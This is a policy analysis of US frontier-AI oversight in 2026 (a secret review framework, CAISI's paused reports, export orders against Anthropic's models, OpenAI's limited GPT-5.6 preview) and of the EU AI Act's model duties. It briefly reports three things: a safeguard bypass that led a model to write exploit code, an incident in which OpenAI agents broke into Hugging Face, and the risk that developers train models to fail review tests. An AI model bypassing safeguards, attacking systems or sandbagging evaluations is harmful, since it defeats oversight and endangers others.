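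The same day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* cited three people familiar with the discussions as saying that the White House did not plan to release the text. The order does not require officials to publish the framework, but the text is unclassified, so they could still release it without declassifying anything.

Pressure to publish the framework grew over the next few weeks. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, requested a copy under the Freedom of Information Act. On 3 September, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies, amid allegations that the administration could use the framework to hide corruption. Outsiders cannot check this allegation without seeing the text. A few days later, more than 25 organisations from the left and right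 wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for enforceable federal AI rules, led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

As far as news reports show, by early December the White House had not published the framework, the full text had not leaked, and officials had not publicly named any model as a covered frontier model. Some models may still have been designated, because the order does not require the NSA to announce designations. The agency's deputy director said in August that it wanted access to "all" models, DiMolfetta reported. Administration officials met the big AI companies on 3 December, but the White House statement summarised in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*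 dealt with a separate voluntary accord on internal controls and auditors.

### What reporters learned of its contents

Public knowledge of the framework comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. According to Axios, they said it defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. It doesn't clearly define the last two terms. One source told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies they would know a frontier model when they were making one.

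The framework's reported definition is difficult to reconcile with the order. Trump called for a measured threshold of cyber capability and did not limit it to closed models. The order would therefore cover an open-weight model that was good enough at hacking, but the framework excludes all open-weight models. The framework might also cover a closed model that was mediocre at hacking but dangerous in biology. The benchmark may have been unfinished in August and the looser wording a stopgap, but outsiders can't tell which definition officials apply.

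Officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). They would have to change the procedure, because once a model's weights are published, there is no later release to review. American developers could still submit open-weight models before publishing them, but the government would have no such opportunity to review Chinese ones.

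Officials from several agencies would take part in the review. They encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing at that stage makes the results more relevant to what customers will get, but leaves little time to fix a problem. The model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it.

Employees would also have limited access to the model during those 30 days, but the reports don't make clear whose employees. If the limit applies to government staff, it is an ordinary security measure. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) seems to refer to the developer's own staff, which would be a much bigger concession because companies often use a model internally before they sell it. Models can be dangerous before they are released. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model was involved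 when the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

According to Axios, the final text also included no procedure for companies to tell the public about incidents that a model causes before its release. The Hugging Face attack was such an incident, and it happened while officials were still writing the framework.

### The pause in CAISI's reports

A week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public assessments. According to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the pause was to last while agencies put the order into effect, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials behind it. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, saying only that many agencies were contributing to the President's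 AI agenda.

Later statements mostly repeat the Journal's account. Budd wrote on 26 June about "reports" of the instruction and asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* treated the instruction as fact and cited two sources who said CAISI was still testing models. Representative Ro Khanna (2026) complained on 13 August that results were "no longer being published", but in the next paragraph he cited findings from a July evaluation by CAISI.

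The halt was not complete. On 17 July CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), about an open-weight Chinese model. It also worked with the UK AI Security Institute on a preliminary assessment of another, Kimi K3, which completed the institute's 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The instruction was probably genuine, since nobody in the administration has denied it. Either it did not apply to Chinese models or officials made exceptions for them.

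The GLM-5.2 report also contains scores for American models. CAISI tested these with the developers' outer safeguards switched off, to measure what the models could do at their most dangerous:

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF Archive Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

In ExploitBench, a model gets a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw, along with the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. There are 41 such flaws, and the score is the share of possible steps towards full control that the model achieves. CTF Archive consists of hacking puzzles, and both benchmarks are public. Six weeks after Trump ordered a classified test of hacking ability, another part of his government was publishing unclassified measurements of the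 same ability, including results for a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public.

Which models are covered also depends heavily on the choice of test and threshold. A 50% threshold on ExploitBench would cover only Mythos Preview, while a 70% threshold on the puzzles would cover only GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 is barely above 70%, and CAISI gives a margin of error of 2.7 points either way, so a second run could easily put it below the threshold. A developer whose model scores near a classified threshold has good reason to want the score and its margin of error, but under the order officials share these only if they think it appropriate.

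CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In late November the latest assessment on its home page was still that of GLM-5.2, though NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's job as leading "unclassified evaluations". The public had no right to its results before June either. The Congressional Research Service notes that earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency. The British institute's findings reach the public more often, partly because companies include them in their system cards. Transformer reported that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models listed several weaknesses that the British institute had found and none from CAISI.

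### Reasons for secrecy

The arguments for keeping the government's tests secret are good ones, but each covers only some of the four things that officials might publish:

| Reason | Test | Threshold | Decision on a model | List of partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers could train on the test or cheat | Yes | Slightly | No | No |
| Attackers could use the information | Yes | No | Until someone fixes the flaw | Yes, to pick targets for theft |
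| Foreign states could learn what the NSA can do | Yes | Possibly | Possibly | No |
| Developers have trade secrets | No | No | Mostly until release | No |

The GLM-5.2 report contains some evidence for the first reason. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private, they scored 41.7% and 60.7%. GLM-5.2's score was therefore 86% of Claude's on the public test and 69% on the private one. PortBench may be harder in ways that suit Claude, but the larger gap would also be expected if GLM-5.2 had seen some of the public problems in training.

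Developers might cheat to score low on a test that triggers government review. A company that wanted to avoid the label could train its model to fail or refuse the known questions while leaving its hacking ability otherwise intact. Keeping the questions secret makes this much harder.

Benchmark questions can be kept secret without being classified. PortBench is unclassified but private, and so is a set of 600 chemistry questions from Scale AI, a company that works with the renamed CAISI. Scale's policy chief said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so Scale held the data back. It still described the test and published overall results, including an average accuracy of about 50%.

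Classification is easier to justify when the test contains the NSA's own knowledge. Hickok, who criticizes the order, accepts that a public benchmark would let adversaries work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. If the NSA tested models on an undisclosed flaw in a particular router, publishing the test would help criminals attack that router. It would also reveal to foreign governments that the NSA knew of the flaw and perhaps used it. But the benchmark could also contain tasks that attackers can already download, like those in ExploitBench, and this argument doesn't justify classifying those.

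How much a threshold reveals depends on how officials express it. A foreign government would learn almost nothing from a score of 60% on a secret test. It would learn more from a threshold such as "can break into a fully patched telephone network without help", because it could infer what the NSA considers both possible and alarming. The US government accepted a similar risk when it published the 40-bit export limit on encryption.

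The order itself promises developers confidentiality and protection of their intellectual property in decisions about individual models. A company has a fair claim to both while its model is unreleased. Once the model is on sale and its maker or others have fixed any flaws the review revealed, officials could publish at least the outcome.

The agencies have shown that they can publish a conclusion without the details. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some current cryptography. They judged that there was no immediate and widespread threat, but did not identify the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. Readers had to take the judgment on trust, but they knew that officials had assessed the threat and what they had concluded.

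None of this explains why the framework is private. As reported, it covers who may submit a model, who reviews it, how long that takes and how officials protect it. Attackers might want to know exactly where the model is stored during the review, but officials could remove that from a public version. The Daily Signal reported two defences of the secrecy: national security and that the document is still evolving. The second defence is weak because agencies often publish drafts and guidance they expect to revise. Neil Chilson, also of the Abundance Institute, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but added, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works."

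### Small developers, allies and the view that there is little to hide

The secrecy affects companies unequally. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could read a draft and ask for changes, while officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the talks. A small company building a closed model doesn't know how to contact the government about it, what it would have to hand over or whether its model is capable enough to be covered. Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, told the Daily Signal that nobody had a good understanding of what would put a model "in the penalty box".

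Many small companies may never need to know, because sources expect the framework to leave out less advanced systems. Exclusion lets open-weight developers avoid a review that their closed competitors face, but Nolan reports that some fear customers will come to prefer closed models that seem "government-approved". A bank, for example, might ask a supplier whether officials had reviewed its model. There is no public evidence yet that customers are doing so, and if officials keep the names of reviewed models secret, only the companies could advertise a review. Publishing the framework would at least let an open-weight developer explain to a customer that its model was never eligible for a review and so had not failed one.

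Allied governments are also uncertain of their status under the order, and reporters could not establish whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment to Axios, and the United Kingdom did not reply. The question matters most to Britain, whose AI Security Institute often tests American models before release. If the institute counts as a partner, it would get a covered model only after the American government has had it for up to 30 days. Otherwise, it would depend on private arrangements with each company. Hickok doubts that many foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify AI systems for them in any case. It would be especially hard for them to rely on a certificate if they could see neither the test nor the procedure.

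Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that the framework, as a rulebook for keeping the public safe, cannot work if only the technology companies know the rules. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put oversight under civilian leadership, wanted it in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned". These critics assume that the framework contains substantial rules, but a columnist for Semafor suspected that it doesn't yet. He agreed that secrecy inspires no confidence, and pointed out that regulators do not test drugs or cars by secret methods. But he argued that nobody knows how to certify a model as safe, and that the framework's practical value is in giving the government a head start in using new models for attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway.

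The reports from the August meeting support him on the first point, since a framework that leaves "state-of-the-art" and "national security risk" undefined gives officials few rules to apply. He is probably right about the head start as well. Three days after the order, Trump told the national security agencies to work with companies on making the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The NSA would be testing models that it also wants to use, so it has a reason to welcome the capabilities that the benchmark is meant to flag. But a document about how companies submit models need not include the agency's plans for using them. If the framework contains as little as he thinks, publishing it would do the government almost no harm, and developers could stop guessing what it requires.

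## The government's restrictions on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

The framework was still two months from completion when the government began to restrict American frontier models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Two weeks later OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers at officials' request. Anthropic faced criminal penalties if it disobeyed. OpenAI could in principle have refused, but critics doubt that it had much choice after the order against Anthropic.

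### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. That Friday, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026), Lutnick told the company that until further notice it needed a licence to send either model abroad or transfer it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply, according to a Reuters story carried by Dawn.

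Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. With such a letter, the department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something it could previously export freely. The requirement starts at once, and officials don't have to invite public comments first, as the legal publication Lawfare explains. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists the two legal grounds that Lutnick cited:

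- a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security
- a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the first power before.

Axios first reported the order that day, and Anthropic published a statement about it that night. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Bloomberg published the letter itself four days later.

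### Why a limit on foreigners cut off everyone

Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore applied both to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco and to a customer in Toronto. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company switched the models off altogether because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

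People usually sign up for an AI service with an email address and a form that doesn't ask their nationality. A provider can estimate a user's location from the network address, but the R Street Institute points out that a commercial VPN easily disguises it. The order also didn't prevent an American from passing a model's answers to a foreigner.

Anthropic could eventually have built an identity check, and it now asks applicants to its cyber programme for government ID. It could hardly have checked the hundreds of millions of people who, by its own count, had access to Fable. But with a few days' notice, it might have kept Mythos 5 running for its Glasswing partners, because it had already vetted those organisations and employers usually know which of their staff are citizens.

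### Whether access to a model is an export

The department probably did not have the power to do this. The export rules restrict the "release" of "technology" to foreigners, where "technology" means roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. A Fable user receives only the model's answers, never its weights or code.

The Harvard essay cites two precedents against the department's position. In a 2016 rule, BIS, the department's export control bureau, explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. The regulations also let a company give a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Mayer Brown adds that in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS did not treat remote use of cloud software as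 an export.

The second legal ground concerns military intelligence services in a limited set of countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear of foreign intelligence services some factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

Lawfare considered the government's legal basis at least plausible on its face. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that a model's individual answers might count as technology if someone needs them to make a controlled item. The department could also argue that access amounts to release because rivals can train their own models on the answers. The Harvard essay replies that the order covered whole models and named no controlled item that their answers would help to make. A licence requirement for answers about missile guidance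 would be easier to defend than one for a model that mostly writes emails and software.

On 23 June a customer, Legion, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order. Legion is an American company that makes litigation software and has employees in Canada. The government lifted the order seven days later, so the court may never have to decide whether access is an export.

### Officials' reasons

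By Anthropic's account, the order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way of prompting Fable that got past its safeguards. Fable then identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Officials and reporters have also mentioned other reasons:

- Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models.
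- An unnamed official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks.
- Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported a concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

These reasons call for different remedies. Anthropic could answer the first concern with a better safeguard and the last by dropping a partner. Blocking particular countries would be a more natural response to the concern about foreign intelligence services, and weak government defences would take time to fix, whatever Anthropic did. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, were still asking Lutnick what criteria he would use to lift the order and who would decide.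 In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they also asked whether other public models had the same capability.

Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. If this is right, an attacker who lost access to Fable could have done the same work with a cheaper model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models it tested, so Amazon and the government could check the results.

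At a House hearing in July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler neither confirmed nor denied a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the order, according to S&P Global (2026). He said it came from the department's own evaluation of the risks and that CAISI was the unit responsible for such assessments. But Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and their replacements and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The two statements can both be true, because strong safeguards can still be too weak for a very dangerous model. Without a published assessment, outsiders can't tell what the department found wrong.

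It is also unclear how much warning Anthropic had. The official who spoke to Axios said the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable beforehand and approved its deployment. Both accounts could be true if officials changed their minds after hearing from Amazon. The difference matters to other developers because companies that submit models for testing want to know whether the government might withdraw its approval within three days.

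Part of the trouble was that nobody had an agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It proposes to score a bypass on four questions:

1. How far does it take an attacker beyond what existing tools can do?
2. How many kinds of attack does it help with?
3. How little effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
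4. How easily can other people find it?

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score very low on the first question. With a public scale like this, the government could announce in advance which scores justify a shutdown. However, companies shouldn't be the only ones scoring bypasses of their own products.

### The terms of restoration

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts wrote to Lutnick on 14 June in support of Anthropic. The number of signatories later passed 120, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. On 15 June the company's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department, and talks continued almost daily. Lutnick then relaxed the order in two further letters:

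| Date of letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for any foreign person | Licence needed for any foreign person |
| 26 June | No licence needed for listed organisations and their foreign staff, or for Anthropic's own foreign staff | No change |
| 30 June | No licence needed | No licence needed |

The order lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June. Some sources count 19 because Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

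Annex A of the 26 June letter listed the approved organisations. Semafor reported that there were more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Glasswing previously had about 200 members in more than 15 countries. Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fatimah (2026) noted in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that it was unclear which companies were on it.

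The list turned a rule about exports into a restriction on which domestic customers could use the model. The original order concerned only foreigners, so an American company with an all-American staff never needed a licence. But Anthropic had switched the model off for everyone, and now restored it only to organisations the government had approved.

To get Fable back, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. It also promised to:

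- give designated government partners earlier access to important new models and their safeguards
- tell officials quickly about serious bypasses
- supply staff and computing power for joint research
- work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Some of this continued earlier work, since Anthropic had collaborated with the government on testing for nearly two years. But Lutnick had also written on 26 June that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He gave no details, and neither side has explained what the commitment on releases involves.

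### OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6

On 25 June, the day before Lutnick's second letter, Axios reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved partners at first (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). The offices were the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

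OpenAI complied the next day. It announced three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, and said it had shown the government their capabilities in advance. At the government's request, it was releasing them first to what it called "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government".

That wording leaves open whether officials only received the names or could also reject them. Other accounts suggest that customers needed official approval. The Associated Press reported that only customers approved by the administration would have access (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* relayed a report in The Information that chief executive Sam Altman had told staff the administration would approve customers case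 by case, but TechSpot could not establish the criteria.

The approved partners were all based in the United States, but The New Indian Express' *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* reported that the partners' overseas employees could also use the models. OpenAI could easily enforce this limit because it only had to know which organisation an account belonged to. Two weeks earlier, the government had given Anthropic a limit based on each user's nationality, which Anthropic could not enforce.

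OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, but Altman announced the limited preview as "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI wrote that this kind of government process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, companies, cyber defenders and foreign partners. It expected the preview to last a few weeks while it worked with officials on a repeatable process for later models.

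On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. This suggests that OpenAI needed permission, although the phrase is Axios's and the government has never described its role that way.

### Government influence over partner lists

A week after the GPT-5.6 release, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which the government and companies share information about software flaws. On 17 July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that the administration was now deciding which organisations could use the newest models. According to Quartz (2026), one person also told CNBC that Gold Eagle would create a central body to decide on partners. Anthropic and OpenAI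 would then need the government's agreement before giving anyone early access.

A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases. The official told CNBC that all cooperation is voluntary and that the companies still decide when and how widely to release their models. The Greek news site reporter.gr covers this denial at some length in *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*.

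The evidence for June favours CNBC's sources. Lutnick's letter refers to a list of approved organisations, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that companies decide everything. Anthropic wrote on 30 June, when it no longer needed a licence for anyone, that it was still coordinating with the government to give Mythos 5 to the rest of its Glasswing partners.

The claim about Gold Eagle is weaker because it rested on one person's description of a plan, and the companies' later programmes don't fit it well. By October Anthropic was admitting individual security researchers itself and involving the government only in applications for its highest cyber tier. The government seems to have kept some influence over the most sensitive access without controlling the whole process.

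Companies that want to become trusted partners have had little information about the programme. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly among the most sought-after in corporate America. Fortune (2026) reported that the list of partners was still unpublished when companies agreed to the framework in August. A power company without an invitation could not tell whether officials had rejected it, had never considered it, or were leaving the choice to Anthropic.

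### The dispute over de facto licensing

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank the Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case that the voluntary scheme is voluntary in name only. It argues that the government sets the standard for a model, influences who gets it early, and indicates when the public may have it, and that these measures together amount to a licence. No statute gives the President that power, and in Executive Order 14409 he said he did not intend to create a licensing requirement. But the think tank argues that, after the order against Anthropic, every developer knows what may happen if it refuses a request.

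The order and the request to OpenAI came two weeks apart, but that doesn't prove that one led to the other. OpenAI had its own reasons to cooperate, since it was negotiating over future releases and considered the preview the quickest way to a general launch. Both companies had also filed confidentially for stock market listings at valuations near $1 trillion, so a fight with the government would have come at a bad time for both.

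Kessler provided better evidence at the July hearing, when Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. S&P Global reported Kessler's reply that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the spread of a model, and that any company tempted to skip the process in the President's order now knows it. This is close to an official statement of the critics' argument. A developer may decline the review, but the official in charge of export controls has told Congress that he could then restrict the spread of its model.

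The government can fairly argue that it needs some power over dangerous releases, and that asking first is gentler than ordering. Even its critics accept part of this. The Center for American Progress writes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. The disagreement is mostly about whether officials must follow rules that apply to everyone.

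When a company applies for an export licence, the Departments of State, Defense and Energy also review the application. Kessler told the committee that an "is informed" letter needed no such review. In June, one department could therefore cut off every customer on its own authority, while several departments would normally have a say in restoring access for any one of them. Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

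The most direct test would be a developer that declined a request and released its model without consequences, but no such case is known. According to the official who spoke to Axios, Anthropic declined a request to pause, and the order followed. This is a single, disputed case, but other developers would be unwise to ignore it.

### Procurement as leverage

The government is also a large customer, so it can pressure developers without using export law. If the Pentagon decided to buy only models that had been through the voluntary review, any developer that wanted military contracts would have to take part. The Pentagon could then require its contractors to use only reviewed models for military work, and the contractors would pass the requirement on to their software suppliers. Many of these firms would find it simplest to use the same model for their civilian business. A developer could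 still legally skip the review, but it would lose much of the market.

There is no public evidence that any agency has made contracts depend on the framework. But the government has tried to do serious damage to an AI company through procurement. After the dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons in early 2026, it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. It ordered federal agencies to permanently stop using the company's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even non-military business. Anthropic's customers include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the ban on contractors could have cost it far more than losing the government's own contracts.

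In late August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She called the record the government submitted to justify its actions "slim" in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

The ruling makes open retaliation riskier, but it would probably not prevent milder pressure through purchasing. Agencies normally decide what they want to buy, and requiring prior security testing would look like ordinary caution. If an agency published that requirement and applied it to every supplier, developers could at least plan for it. An unwritten preference for cooperative companies would be much harder to challenge, because a company that lost a contract would struggle to show why it lost.

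The leverage also grows with the government's use of AI, because developers have more to lose by falling out with a bigger customer.

### Security gained and costs to customers

The clearest security gain from the June order is the new classifier, which blocks one bypass technique in more than 99% of cases. That is a small improvement if the technique exposed only capabilities that other models already had. Anthropic might have made the same repair without a shutdown, as developers routinely do when someone reports a bypass. The order probably made the company move faster and promise more cooperation with the government than it would have otherwise.

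The government may have had a better case for restricting Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is much better at attacking systems. But only selected partners had it, and they were using it to find and repair flaws. Anthropic's other models, presumably including the older Mythos Preview, stayed available, so defenders could still use those. If the Korean partner was a real risk, officials could have asked Anthropic to remove that partner. They may have had secret evidence of a wider threat, but neither the letters nor Kessler's testimony revealed any.

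Officials hoped that the preview of GPT-5.6 would let intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals or hostile governments had the model. They have not published what the agencies found. The 13-day preview also gave approved partners a head start, which a large company could use to fix its own products. It was too short to help much with open-source software, whose maintainers were already far behind in fixing the flaws that Anthropic had reported.

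The harm from the restrictions is easier to identify than to measure. Fable had been available for only three days, so few customers can have built anything important on it. The same order against a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would do far more harm. Legion's complaint is an early example of such harm, because an American company lost a product over a rule aimed at foreigners. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported growing concern among developers and their customers about the government's willingness to intervene.

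Some of the disruption continued after the models came back. Anthropic concedes that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Programmers therefore get answers from an older model more often, at least until Anthropic refines the classifier.

Foreign customers had the least protection. Allied governments and companies could not get onto a list of American institutions, and European officials told reporters they were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington. A foreign bank that relies on an American model now has good reason to keep a substitute ready. An open-weight model would be an obvious choice because nobody can cut off the bank's access to it by sending a letter.

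## The EU AI Act: graduated duties under a public law

A European bank that depends on an American model can do little about decisions made in Washington, but European regulators have some power over the company that supplies the model. The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, sets duties for any developer that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the developer is based, and adds further duties for the most advanced models. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the Union's executive), has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

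The Act imposes graduated duties on developers, whereas an access tier grades users. A developer that meets its duties may sell even the most advanced model to anyone, and it doesn't need the Commission's approval before release. The Act affects access only indirectly, by requiring the developer of an advanced model to reduce the risks it creates. One way to do so is to limit the model to vetted users at first. The developer still decides which users to vet and whether a hospital gets access before a software company.

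### Two classes of model

Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists the main duties. The upper class consists of models with "systemic risk":

| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary open-source model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
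| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | No | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Track and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model against theft and hacking | No | No | Yes |

The Commission's guidelines, which PPC Land (2025) reproduces, define systemic risks as those that are specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the European market. The Commission includes help with chemical, biological or nuclear attacks, hacking, large-scale manipulation, and loss of human control over a model.

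A model enters the upper class if it has "high-impact capabilities". The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it considers the model's capabilities or impact equivalent.

Open-weight models can also fall into the Act's upper class, where they lose the open-source exemptions. The American framework reportedly excludes open-weight models altogether. The difference matters most before release, when the developer can still test the model and decide not to publish it, because copies cannot be recalled afterward.

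### Notification, objection and designation

The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the procedure:

1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line, or of learning that a model will cross it.
2. With the notification, it may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite the compute used.
3. The Commission rejects the argument if the developer hasn't proved its case, and the model stays in the upper class.
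4. If a developer fails to notify, or a model below the line looks dangerous enough, the Commission may designate the model itself. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.
5. The developer of an individually designated model may ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has new reasons.
6. The Commission publishes a list of the models with systemic risk and keeps it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

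A developer can usually tell before training ends whether it will have to notify the European Commission, because training takes considerable planning and the developer allocates the computing power in advance, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains. De Mooy wants this kind of predictability from the American government.

The right to object is fairly narrow. The developer bears the burden of proof, and according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), its case must rest on the model's capabilities. A developer can't avoid the duties by showing that it is small or that they are expensive. Six months is also a long wait in a field where Anthropic could remake its access tiers in that time.

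The Commission must consider a published set of criteria when it decides whether to designate an individual model. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* begins with the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the compute. The annex also covers test results and the model's reach, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access. The criteria have no fixed weights, so a developer below the compute threshold can't be certain that the Commission won't designate its model, but it does know which criteria the Commission would consider.

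### Powers over the developer

The Commission can demand documents and information from the developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the scientific panel has raised an alarm, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through its ordinary interface or by other technical means, and this can include access to the source code.

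The Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that ignores a request. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter, according to the text that DATUREX reproduces.

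The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage takes over at a turnover of

€15 million / 0.03 = €500 million,

so for the largest developers the fixed sum is irrelevant.

The Commission must also follow procedures that Lutnick didn't have to follow when he wrote to Anthropic in June. Article 94 of the *EU AI Act* gives developers the procedural rights in an older regulation on product safety. Officials must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before they act. In an emergency they can postpone the hearing, so an official who believed a model was about to cause a disaster could act the same evening but would have to hear the company soon afterwards.

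### Confidential reports under the Code of Practice

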